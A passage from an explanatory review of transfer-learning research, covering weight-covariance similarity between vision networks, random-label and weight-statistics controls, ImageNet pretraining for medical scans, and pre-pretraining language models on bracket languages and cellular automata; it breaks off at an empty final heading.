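For two shrunken covariances C₁ and C₂, the basic measure of similarity is

cos θ(C₁, C₂) = ‖C₁^½ C₂^½‖₁ / √(tr C₁ · tr C₂)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the singular values and tr, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. It equals 1 for identical covariances and 0 for covariances with no direction in common. The measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

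Unrelated covariances can still score high. If one has eigenvalues 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and another has the two reversed, their leading directions are at right angles, but the cosine is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8 because both covariances spread over the same two dimensions. Guth and Ménard therefore define zero on their scale as the score between C₁ and a randomly rotated copy of it, OC₁Oᵀ.

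Noise also keeps the score below 1 when two networks have learned exactly the same thing. Shrinkage corrects the eigenvalues but leaves the estimated eigenvectors tilted. In the example with an observed eigenvalue of 6, the formulas of Donoho and colleagues put the estimated eigenvector about 31 degrees away from the true one. For the upper reference point, Guth and Ménard draw n random units from a distribution with covariance C₁ plus the starting variance, estimate a new covariance Ĉ₁ from them in the usual way, and compare it with C₁. The normalized similarity is

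S(C₁, C₂) = [cos θ(C₁, C₂) − cos θ(C₁, OC₁Oᵀ)] / [cos θ(C₁, Ĉ₁) − cos θ(C₁, OC₁Oᵀ)]

Even with this correction, a perfect match can score less than 1, because the upper reference point includes one round of sampling noise while a comparison of two trained networks includes two. If the direction with eigenvalue 6 were the only one learned, the cosine would be about 0.73 between two independent estimates and 0.86 between the truth and one estimate, so two networks with identical encodings would score about 0.86. A better ceiling is the score of two networks that differ only in their starting weights, which Guth and Ménard also report.

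The lower reference point may be too easy to exceed. A random rotation scrambles everything, including structure that the architecture imposes on every network, such as the division of the inputs into ten filtered versions of each channel. Two networks that both relied mainly on the smoothest of the ten filters could therefore score above zero without having learned the same channel mixing.

### What the networks share

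To compare networks trained on different datasets, Guth and Ménard used the same architecture throughout and reduced all photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. The datasets included CIFAR-100, the first five categories of CIFAR-10, and two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet categories.

Two networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights learned very similar channel eigenvectors. Networks trained on different datasets, including the two trained on separate ImageNet categories, also had similar eigenvectors over a range of layers. The similarity declined steadily with depth. Guth and Ménard expected this because the last layers have to be specific to each task's categories.

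They also measured how many directions each layer learns, using the average rank of the eigenvectors weighted by eigenvalue:

r = Σ kλₖ / Σ λₖ

Two eigenvalues of 3 and 1, for example, give r = (1 × 3 + 2 × 1)/4 = 1.25. The value of r rose with depth and was higher for datasets with more categories or more varied pictures. Networks trained on richer data learn more directions, and the overlap between networks is in the leading ones, so the shared encoding is not a fixed list that every network learns in full.

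In the maps of similarity between individual eigenvectors, solid black marks a cosine at least five times 1/√d, the typical value for two random directions in d dimensions. In a layer with 512 input channels, d is 5,120, so black can mean a cosine of only 0.07. The maps show where the networks agree more than expected by chance, but the normalized score better measures how much they agree.

This is good evidence for the existence claim in the early and middle layers. The networks started from different weights and were trained on different photographs, the score has a chance baseline, and the comparison covers channel mixing, which contains most of what a convolutional network learns. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the eigenvectors that matched across training runs also accounted for almost all of the accuracy, so the networks use the shared directions, at least for the task they were trained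 on.

### True and random labels

Guth and Ménard also trained networks on ImageNet photographs with randomly assigned labels. Such a network can only memorize the labels, because nothing in a picture predicts them. Two networks with different random labelings had similar channel weights up to the fifth layer. But a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2. Both were trained on the same photographs and had the same architecture, so the photographs and architecture do not by themselves determine the channel encoding.

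The individual labels don't determine the encoding either, since networks trained on different random labelings learn much the same one. The encoding seems to depend instead on whether the labels relate to the content of the pictures. Guth and Ménard suggest that tasks fall into "universality classes", which may depend only on how noisy the labels are. In all their datasets with true labels, the network's task is to name the main object in a photograph, so the universal encoding they found could be specific to object recognition.

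The networks with random labels trained for 360 epochs, rather than the 90 used for true labels, because memorizing takes longer. Some of the dissimilarity may come from the longer training. Training a true-label network for 360 epochs would have shown how much.

The pictures largely determine the encoding in the first layer. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, prove this for Gaussian inputs. With random labels and unstructured starting weights, only the covariance of the inputs distinguishes one direction from another, so the covariance of the trained first-layer weights must, on average, have the same eigenvectors. They observed nearly the same alignment on real photographs with true labels, and attribute this to a patch of 3 × 3 pixels containing almost no information about the category of the whole picture.

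Labels matter more in deeper layers. Guth and colleagues tried to predict the directions each layer learned on CIFAR-10 from the activity entering that layer, without using the labels. The directions in which the activity varied most were close to the best possible choice in early layers but a worse choice in later layers. This result overstates how much the images alone determine, because the layers that produced the activity had been trained on true labels.

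The large comparison of vision models by Mahner and colleagues also supports the conclusion that the similarity between trained networks' representations comes mostly from training, not from the pictures or the architecture alone. On their universality scale, random noise scored 0.030, dimensions computed directly from the input pictures scored 0.031, and dimensions from untrained networks scored 0.047. Trained networks averaged 0.196.

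The random-label result raises a problem for the claim that a universal encoding also explains self-supervised learning and foundation models. Guth and Ménard tested neither kind of model, but they say that training on random labels can be regarded as a self-supervised task. The comparison is reasonable. Maennel and colleagues point out that random labeling becomes an established self-supervised method, Exemplar-CNN, if every picture has its own label and the network sees many altered versions of each picture. But if random labels are a fair stand-in for self-supervision, the experiment found two encodings with little in common, so a shared encoding cannot explain the success of both supervised and self-supervised pretraining. Otherwise, the paper provides no evidence about self-supervised learning.

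### From similar weights to successful transfer

Guth and Ménard ran no transfer experiment, so they could not measure whether the networks with the most similar weights also transferred best. In a transfer experiment with random labels, Maennel and colleagues trained VGG-16, a deeper relative of VGG-11, on 20,000 randomly labeled CIFAR-10 pictures and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 others. Before fine-tuning, they scaled the weights back to their original size to remove the effect of scale. The pretrained network still learned faster than one trained from scratch, on both true and random labels.

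In a small network with one convolutional layer, they replaced the pretrained filters with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. This preserved almost all of the gain in speed. The weight covariance that Guth and Ménard compare can therefore be enough to produce a transfer gain, at least in a first layer.

Maennel and colleagues then left out pretraining. They computed the main directions of variation in the training pictures, used these as first-layer filters, passed the pictures through that layer, and repeated the procedure for the next layer. Finally, they trained the whole network on true labels. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures.

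| Layers set from image statistics | After 100 training steps | After 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| All three | 40% | 56% |

With all three layers set this way, the network did as well as one with three layers pretrained on random labels. The advantage shrank from 9 points after 100 steps to 3 points after 1,000, so most of it was temporary.

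Together with the score of 0.2, these experiments weaken the link between similar encodings and successful transfer. Pretraining on random labels produces an encoding quite unlike the one true labels produce, yet it can speed up later training on true labels. However, the two groups used different networks and training settings, and the small overlap between the encodings might be what helps. The benefit was also limited. In the main VGG-16 example, the network pretrained on random labels ended with lower test accuracy than the one trained from scratch. With a different scale of starting weights and number of random classes, it also learned more slowly. Maennel and colleagues trace the slowdown to later layers, where many units had become so specialized that they stopped responding to the new images. A similar encoding may therefore matter more for final accuracy than for speed, but neither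 group tested this directly.

The weight comparison would make a direct test possible. One could train networks on the two separate sets of ImageNet categories, divide one network's learned directions into those that also appear in the other and those that do not, and transfer each group separately to a third dataset. If universal features explain transfer, the shared directions should provide most of the gain. Removing directions is feasible, since Guth and colleagues have already shown that a network can lose its less important ones without losing accuracy on its own task.

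Guth and Ménard have not published such a test. In an earlier workshop paper, *On the Universality of Neural Codes in Vision* (2023), they wrote that their results "reveal the existence" of a universal code for natural images, but in 2024 they changed the wording to "suggest the existence". As of May 2026, Guth's publication list in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, contained no later comparison of weights across datasets. Guth's more recent work is more cautious about the link to transfer. The memorization experiments with Yu showed that pretraining on random pixels can help a network learn photographs. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a position paper Guth co-wrote, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the weights and representations of different networks surprisingly alike, but add that the range and extent of the convergence "are not fully known".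 They list how similar differently trained large models are as an open problem.

The 2024 experiments cover a narrow range. All the networks are versions of VGG-11, and with 32 × 32 pixel images only the first six of its eight convolutional layers receive a large enough input to be useful. CIFAR and ImageNet both consist of photographs of everyday animals and objects, and even the two ImageNet subsets that share no categories contain the same kinds of fur, foliage, metal and sky. A universal encoding of such photographs would help explain why an ImageNet network is useful for sorting butterflies, but people also start from ImageNet networks to work with X-rays and retinal scans.

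## From ImageNet to medical scans

Researchers made ImageNet networks the standard starting point for medical imaging, even though medical scans have little in common with ImageNet photographs. A chest X-ray contains no fur, foliage or sky, and doctors read it by looking for small local changes in texture rather than for a main object. Any benefit from pretraining must therefore come from either very general features or something other than features, and several groups have used medical scans to test which.

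### Little gain on two large datasets

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared pretrained and randomly initialized networks on about 250,000 photographs of the retina and 223,000 chest X-rays. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50%. On the retinal photographs, ResNet-50, a standard network with about 24 million weights, scored 96.4% when trained from scratch and 96.7% when pretrained on ImageNet. Much smaller networks designed for the study gained at most 0.1 points from pretraining on ImageNet and came within a point of ResNet-50. On the X-rays, pretraining slightly raised the score for some conditions and slightly lowered it for others.

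With only 5,000 retinal photographs for training, pretraining raised ResNet-50's performance from 92.2% to 94.6%. But one of the smaller networks reached 93.6% from scratch, so choosing a network of a more suitable size gave more than half of that gain without pretraining.

To find out how much of the benefit came from features, Raghu and colleagues introduced the weight-statistics control. For each layer, they computed the mean μ and variance σ² of the pretrained weights and drew new weights at random from the Gaussian distribution N(μ, σ²). The new weights have the right overall size, but the filters no longer detect anything in particular. Networks that started this way trained noticeably faster than ones with an ordinary random start. On smaller samples of the retinal photographs, ResNet-50 also became more accurate:

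| Training photographs | Random start | Copied statistics | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 photographs, the statistics alone provided 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained, or 73%. By 100,000 there was almost nothing left to explain.

Some features were reused, mostly near the input. Copying only the first layer of ResNet-50 gave the largest speedup of any single step. But Gabor filters (striped edge detectors generated from a formula) worked equally well as a first layer, so the learned filters were not essential even there. One of the small networks learned no Gabor filters when trained from scratch on retinal photographs, and when it started from ImageNet weights, fine-tuning erased some of the Gabor filters. Such edge detectors may therefore be universal among networks trained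 on everyday photographs but not among all image networks.

Raghu and colleagues also found that measuring feature reuse by how similar layers remain after training can be misleading. Large networks change less during training than small ones, and the lowest layers of ResNet-50 changed little during medical training whether they started from pretrained weights or from random ones, which contain no learned features to reuse.

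### Shuffling the pictures

Neyshabur and colleagues studied the same question by changing the target images instead of the weights. They trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 images from each of four collections: photographs, clip art, chest X-rays and quick line drawings. Pretraining improved accuracy on all four, and the gain was largest on the photographs.

They then cut each target picture into blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling blocks of 8 × 8 pixels leaves little more than edges and texture, and shuffling single pixels leaves nothing for a pretrained stripe detector to detect. As the blocks got smaller, the accuracy gain from pretraining shrank on photographs and clip art but not on line drawings, so something other than visual features must have helped there. Pretrained networks kept their speed advantage because they learned the shuffled pictures about as fast as the intact ones, while randomly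 initialized networks slowed down drastically.

Neyshabur and colleagues credit the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data, such as the distribution of pixel values. Their experiment rules out visual features more convincingly than it identifies another cause. The scale of the starting weights may also contribute, because these networks lacked batch normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer and usually makes that scale less important.

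They also fine-tuned from snapshots saved at different points during ImageNet training. The speedup leveled off with the snapshot from epoch 10, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving with snapshots up to about epoch 60. Faster training and higher accuracy therefore seem to have partly different causes.

### Similar networks in one basin

To see what fine-tuning preserves, Neyshabur and colleagues compared the trained networks layer by layer. These are the CKA scores for chest X-rays, where the stages are successive groups of layers in ResNet-50:

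| Networks compared | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and its ImageNet start | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| One fine-tuned, one from scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The weights show the same contrast. On photographs, the distance between the weights of two networks (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 193 when both were fine-tuned and 815 when both were trained from scratch. On X-rays, the two distances were much closer, at 200 and 255.

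Neyshabur and colleagues offer the explanation that fine-tuned networks stay in one loss basin. Every possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a map, with the network's error as the height of the ground. Training moves the weights downhill, and a basin is a low, fairly flat area with higher ground around it. Their formal definition requires the basin to be convex, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Inside the basin, the error must differ from its mean by no more than a small amount ε on average. Just outside, the error must exceed that mean by at least 2ε on average.

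One can test for a shared basin by walking in a straight line from one trained network, with weights Θ₁, to another, with weights Θ₂:

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂, for λ from 0 to 1

At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two networks' corresponding weights. Accuracy stayed level along the line between two fine-tuned networks, and was sometimes slightly higher in the middle than at the ends, but it dropped in the middle between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from identical random weights. Even a network fine-tuned on clip art and one fine-tuned on photographs appeared to share a basin.

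A shared basin is good evidence that fine-tuning keeps much of what pretraining provided, but it is not evidence of universality, because the two networks were not trained independently. The independently trained networks showed almost no similarity under CKA. However, Raghu and colleagues used canonical correlation instead and found a similarity of 0.65 between the first layers of two ResNet-50s trained on medical images from different random initializations.

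### Random weights, copied statistics and copied weights

The first two studies used only convolutional networks, and Raghu and colleagues' main results came from very large medical datasets. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) applied the weight-statistics control to five datasets and four architectures. Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions that neighboring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. DeiT-S is a vision transformer that has to learn most of this from data. It splits the image into patches and learns which patches should exchange information. Swin-T is a transformer with some of the convolutional assumptions built in.

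Each network started from random weights, random weights with ImageNet statistics, or the ImageNet weights. The cells below list the scores in that order, averaged over five runs. The distance is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of the activity that two image collections produce in an ImageNet-trained network. A lower FID means the collection looks more like ImageNet.

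| Dataset | Images | Distance | DeiT-S | Swin-T | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 (retina) | 3,662 | 160 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 | 0.689 / 0.722 / 0.906 | 0.835 / 0.796 / 0.873 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 |
| DDSM (mammograms) | 10,239 | 155 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 | 0.898 / 0.900 / 0.961 | 0.923 / 0.907 / 0.939 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin) | 25,331 | 141 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 | 0.597 / 0.654 / 0.833 | 0.668 / 0.629 / 0.758 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 |
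| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 224,316 | 181 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 | 0.780 / 0.785 / 0.805 | 0.794 / 0.787 / 0.797 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 |
| Camelyon (lymph node tissue) | 327,680 | 202 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 | 0.936 / 0.948 / 0.968 | 0.956 / 0.956 / 0.958 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 |

The APTOS2019 scores measure agreement with doctors' grades beyond chance, the ISIC scores are recall (the share of cases the network finds), and the rest are AUC. Gains can therefore be compared within a row or between rows that use the same metric.

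For DeiT-S on APTOS2019, pretraining raises the score from 0.684 to 0.894, a gain of 0.210. Copying only the pretrained weights' statistics raises it to 0.721, which is about 18% of that gain. The other 82% depends on the particular arrangement of the pretrained weights, which encodes the learned features.

For ResNet-50 on Camelyon, copied statistics provide 0.011 of the total gain of 0.012 (from 0.948 to 0.960), or 92%. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.008 with random weights and 0.006 with copied weights. The whole gain is therefore about as large as the run-to-run spread, which makes the 92% unreliable.

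Copied weights gave the best average in all twenty cases. Copied statistics did worse than an ordinary random start in nine of them, including four of the five datasets for Inception-v3. Good scaling therefore cannot be the general explanation for higher accuracy. In those nine cases, the gain from copied weights also cannot be split into percentages, because the statistics would have a negative share.

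Matsoukas and colleagues then copied the pretrained weights only up to a certain depth and gave the later layers random weights with the same statistics as the pretrained ones. DeiT-S got most of its benefit from the early layers, and copying its first 5 blocks worked about as well as copying all 12. Without the pretrained weights, its early layers did not learn to attend to nearby patches. The convolutional networks benefited more evenly across their depth on small datasets and hardly benefited on the large ones.

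### Dataset size, distance and architecture

These results explain much of the disagreement. Raghu and colleagues mainly tested convolutional networks on huge collections of images unlike ImageNet, the combination in which transfer helps least. In the 2022 experiments, ResNet-50 also gained only 0.004 on CheXpert. It gained 0.131 on the skin photographs, which look most like ImageNet, and none of that gain came from weight statistics. DeiT-S still gained 0.052 on CheXpert, because it had more to learn and even 224,000 X-rays were apparently not enough.

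Comparing the five datasets cannot separate the effect of size from that of distance from ImageNet, because the two largest are also the two least like ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues isolated size in their retinal experiments by holding the type of image constant. ResNet-50's gain from transfer fell from 2.4 points with 5,000 photographs to 0.1 with 100,000. Yosinski and colleagues found in 2014 that distance also mattered, since accuracy fell more when features were transferred between man-made and natural categories than between random halves of ImageNet.

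The two groups' results still differ on how much of the gain comes from copied statistics. Both groups trained ResNet-50 to grade diabetic eye disease from thousands of retinal photographs. Copied statistics provided 73% of the gain in the 2019 study, which used 10,000 photographs, but only 7% (0.003 of 0.043) in the study that used APTOS2019. The dataset sizes and architectures are too similar to explain the difference. The groups also used different image resolutions, training settings and scores, any of which might explain it, so neither percentage applies to medical transfer learning in general.

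### General and medical foundation models

The networks in these three studies had 1 to 29 million weights, and the pretrained ones had learned from ImageNet alone. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) used much larger networks, with up to 380 million weights, and pretrained them on up to 300 million labeled pictures. Their largest model beat an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 by 1.2 points of AUC on both mammograms and chest X-rays, and by 5.3 points of accuracy on skin conditions. They did not compare against randomly initialized networks, so their results show the value of more pretraining but not whether pretraining beats training from scratch.

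More recent studies often compare general foundation models with ones made for medicine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, 2025) tested DINOv3, a vision transformer from a model family pretrained by self-supervision on 1.7 billion images. They kept it frozen, so the results reflect its existing features, not how easily it trains. On chest X-rays, it roughly matched BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. On CT scans, the best version had an AUC of 0.798, versus 0.731 for a specialized model that had seen far less data. But on Camelyon tissue slides, the two reported versions scored 0.840 and 0.805, no better than an old ImageNet ResNet-50 (0.842) and far below the pathology model UNI (0.965). DINOv3 failed outright at tracing neurons in electron microscope images and at finding tumors in PET scans, which show metabolic activity rather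 than anatomy.

Distance therefore seems to matter for foundation models too, although "medical" and "non-medical" are poor measures of it. In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models*, Budimir, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared two frozen DINOv3 models of the same size, one trained on everyday pictures and the other on 493 million satellite images, in which rivers and roads branch somewhat like blood vessels. The satellite model was better at outlining vessels in scans of retinal blood flow. It was also better at marking bleeding on wide-angle retinal photographs, with an overlap score of 42.5% against the doctors' outlines, compared with 37.3% for the other model. The two tied at outlining vessels on one set of ordinary retinal photographs. The satellite model sometimes matched or beat models trained on retinal images, although its own training images included none.

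Specialized models still do better when the diagnosis depends on cues that general pretraining misses. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) reports that the general model DINOv2 detected eye disease better than the retinal model RETFound, but was worse at predicting disease elsewhere in the body from retinal images. RETFound itself started from weights pretrained on natural images, so the comparison is not purely between training on photographs and training on scans.

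The difference between architectures also persists. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, fine-tuned networks on about 75,000 chest X-rays. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 0.751 to 0.803 and that of a small vision transformer from 0.648 to 0.778. The gain for ResNet-50 is much larger than the earlier studies would suggest for so many images. Krones stopped training after 30 epochs, so some of that gain may come from faster training and would disappear if the network trained from scratch ran longer.

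Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) ran the most direct repeat of the weight-statistics control in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*. They trained diffusion models to generate CT and MRI images. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. One model works directly on pixels and the other on a compressed version of the image. The scores are Fréchet distances between generated and real scans, so lower is better.

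| Model | Random start | Copied statistics | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel model | 41.27 | 62.64 | 32.34 |
| Compressed-image model | 19.05 | 51.45 | 16.43 |

Both models did far worse starting from random weights with the pretrained weights' statistics than from their default random weights, so the benefit of pretraining must come from how the weights are arranged. This control may be too harsh, because weights drawn this way also lose whatever is useful about the default start. It still shows that copying the scale of the pretrained weights is not enough.

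Dataset size mattered less than the older work would predict. In a smaller pixel model, the gap between pretrained and randomly initialized versions narrowed from 30.0 to 19.0 as the training data grew from a quarter of the dataset to all of its roughly 530,000 images. Generating a scan requires much more detail than naming a disease, which may be why half a million images did not close the gap.

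Georgiou and colleagues also looked for the features involved. Linear probes for 19 types of pathology did about equally well on pretrained and randomly initialized models, even when the models' generated images differed greatly in quality. A measure of spatial organization, which compares the similarity of nearby patches with that of distant patches inside the network, predicted about two-thirds of the gain. This is a correlation across 12 models, so it suggests what pretraining improves but does not prove the cause.

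### Reused features need not be universal

The weight-statistics control separates the effect of features from the effect of weight scale, but it does not separate universal features from non-universal ones, so the 82% for DeiT-S may include the effect of features that a second ImageNet network would lack.

A high similarity score does not prove that a network reused its pretrained features. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) studies models that outline organs and tumors in CT scans. It reports that their lower and middle layers were highly similar before and after fine-tuning, as measured by CKA. This compares a network with its own starting point, and large networks can stay close to that point for reasons unrelated to reuse. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026) instead compares a pretrained network with one trained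 from scratch, and reports that greater similarity in the middle layers went with a larger gain. The researchers treat this as supporting evidence for reuse, not proof. If anything, this comparison is closer to a test of universality, because the similarity shows that the network trained from scratch found some of the same structure on its own.

*Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) compared two ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned for seven medical tasks, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a radiology collection of similar size. The ImageNet network usually did slightly better. The two networks had distinct representations, which grew further apart during fine-tuning, yet they made similar predictions. How much a network's representations changed during fine-tuning did not correlate with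 how much it had gained from pretraining. Two networks can therefore reach similar results through largely different features, although an overall similarity score could miss a small set of shared features that accounts for most of their performance.

The satellite results also count against a purely universal explanation. Both DINOv3 models presumably detect edges, textures and simple shapes, so these shared features cannot explain why one model is better at finding bleeding in the retina. The difference must come from features that one model lacks or represents less well than the other. The better model was trained on less data, so a larger training set cannot explain its advantage.

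Some of Krones's results point the other way. The small vision transformer reached an AUC of 0.774 on chest X-rays after self-supervised pretraining on cross-sectional retinal scans, almost the same as the 0.778 it reached from ImageNet. Retinal scans and ImageNet's photographs have little visible content in common, so features shared by both may provide nearly the whole gain of 0.13. Weight scale is an unlikely alternative explanation, since copying weight statistics did not help the similar DeiT-S on chest X-rays in 2022. But nobody has checked whether the two pretrained transformers learned the same features, and self-supervised pretraining on the target X-rays did better than either, at 0.802.

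## Training on brackets and cellular automata before language

Several groups have found that a language model learns English faster if it first trains on strings of brackets. This method, called pre-pretraining, adds a short phase of training on artificial sequences before ordinary training on text. The brackets are the source task and the text is the target task. Brackets and English have far less in common than retinal scans and chest X-rays, which share edges and textures, so if the method works, it must transfer something other than shared content.

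*Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (Budnikov and Yamshchikov, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained a network on music, Java code or nested parentheses and then adapted only its input and output layers to Spanish. The network predicted Spanish better than one that started from random weights.

### What predicting brackets requires

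A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In a bracket language, every token is an opening or closing bracket of some type. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used 64 types in most of their experiments. With three types, the two main languages look like this:

| Language | Sample | Brackets that can close after `( [ {` |
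|---|---|---|
| Nested | `( [ { } ] )` | only `}` |
| Interleaved | `( [ { ] ) }` | `}`, `]` or `)` |

At most steps, the generator opens a new bracket half the time and closes an open one the other half. After `( [ {`, a model that has fully learned the nested language gives `}` probability 1/2 and divides the rest among the 64 opening brackets. To predict the closing bracket, it has to find the latest bracket that is still open, skipping pairs that have already closed. In the interleaved language, each of the three matching closing brackets has probability 1/6 after the same sequence. The model only needs to count brackets of each type, because a type is open whenever it has more opening brackets than closing ones so far.

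Sentences contain similar long-distance links. In "The butterflies that the biologist photographed are rare", "are" has to agree with "butterflies", not with the nearer noun, "biologist". Hu and colleagues expected an artificial language to help if it had such links and a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, could learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer sequences. Theory suggests that transformers learn counting rules especially reliably, which is a reason to train on interleaved brackets.

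### A third fewer tokens

Hu and colleagues first tested a model with 160 million weights, which they trained on web text for 10,000 steps. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.016.

| First phase | Final loss on web text |
|---|---|
| None | 3.780 |
| Interleaved brackets | 3.741 |
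| Nested brackets | 3.743 |
| More web text | 3.754 |
| Copied sequences, such as 123123 | 3.792 |
| Random integers | 3.798 |

Training first on random integers did not help, so the benefit depends on what the first phase contains. The researchers also generated sequences with the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples as the interleaved language, but without its rule. These helped less than the interleaved language, which suggests that the rule matters.

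In the largest experiment, a model with 1 billion weights trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A second model trained first on 0.03 billion tokens of interleaved brackets and matched the first model's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, about 33% fewer. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that the final losses differed by only about 0.6%. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to many tokens.

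The brackets may not account for all of the saving. In the smaller model, 500 steps on interleaved brackets replaced about 3,600 steps of later training on text, but 500 steps on web text replaced about 3,300. It is hard to see how 500 steps of text could teach as much as 3,300 steps of the same kind of text, so part of the benefit probably comes from splitting the training into two phases, each with its own learning-rate schedule.

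The saving also varies from run to run, and Hu and colleagues ran the large experiment only once. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tried the method on English and five other European languages, with three runs per setup that differed only in their random choices. For their smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of language, bracket rule and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The brackets helped in all three runs in 20 combinations, hurt in all three in 6, and gave mixed results in the other 22. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of eight combinations. The tokenizer that split the bracket numbers into single digits accounted for only 5 of the 20 consistent gains, so how the brackets are written also matters.

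### The attention heads that stay important

In a transformer, components called attention heads let each token take in information from earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues tested whether the heads a model uses for brackets remain useful for language. After training the model on brackets, they searched for the half of the heads that best preserved its ability to predict brackets. They then trained the full model on text and switched off the other half, replacing each of those heads with its average output.

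The remaining heads predicted text better than random sets of the same size and better than the half that was unimportant for brackets, but not as well as the full model. Their performance fell more on word forms than on sentence structure, as expected if they mainly track structure.

This is good evidence that the model reuses something from the bracket phase, but the test only tracks which heads are important, not what they do. A head could stay important because its earlier training gave it an advantage over other heads, even if the operation it performs changes completely.

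### Cellular automata before text

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change by the same rule, each according to its neighbors' states. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 12 × 12 grids with ten possible states per cell. The rule was a small neural network with random weights, which computed each cell's next state from the 3 × 3 block of cells centered on it.

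Every training sequence had a new rule and a random starting grid. Lee and colleagues removed static and repetitive sequences by discarding any that the compression program gzip could shrink to half their size or less. They then cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells and turned each block into one of 10,000 tokens. To predict the next grid, the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

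*Learning to Learn a Language* applies the same principle to a model that trains only on artificial data. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a new artificial language ℓ generates every sequence, and the best possible prediction of the next token y_t is

p(y_t | y_<t) = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ | y_<t) · p(y_t | ℓ, y_<t)

where y_<t stands for the tokens so far. Each possible language gets a weight according to how well it explains those tokens, and the prediction is the weighted average. As the sequence gets longer, the weight concentrates on the true language. Learning to do this is different from learning any one language.

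Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion weights first on 164 million automaton tokens and then on 4 to 13 billion tokens of web text, mathematics or code. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

| Target text | No first phase | Web text first | Brackets first | Automata first |
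|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 14.69 | 14.36 | 13.82 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 8.14 | 7.91 | 7.70 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Training on the automata first gave the best results on all three. In a model with 3 billion weights, trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, it lowered perplexity by about 6%, and the model reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. It even beat a first phase that used ten times as much educational web text. The effect on reasoning was modest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

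Between the two phases, Lee and colleagues replaced the output layer and the embeddings, the weights that turn each token into a vector, so nothing the model had learned about a particular token could carry over directly. Resetting the attention weights reduced the gain the most, while resetting some other layers slightly improved the results on web text. In a smaller model, copying only the statistics of the pretrained weights provided just 4% of the gain.

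Some attention heads, called induction heads, can help predict repeated text. If a text contains "monarch butterfly" and later "monarch" again, an induction head can look back to "butterfly", which is a good guess for the next word. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many heads with this look-back pattern as models with random weights. This comparison does not show that training on automata produces more of these heads than training on text does.

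### Larger models and linguistic tests

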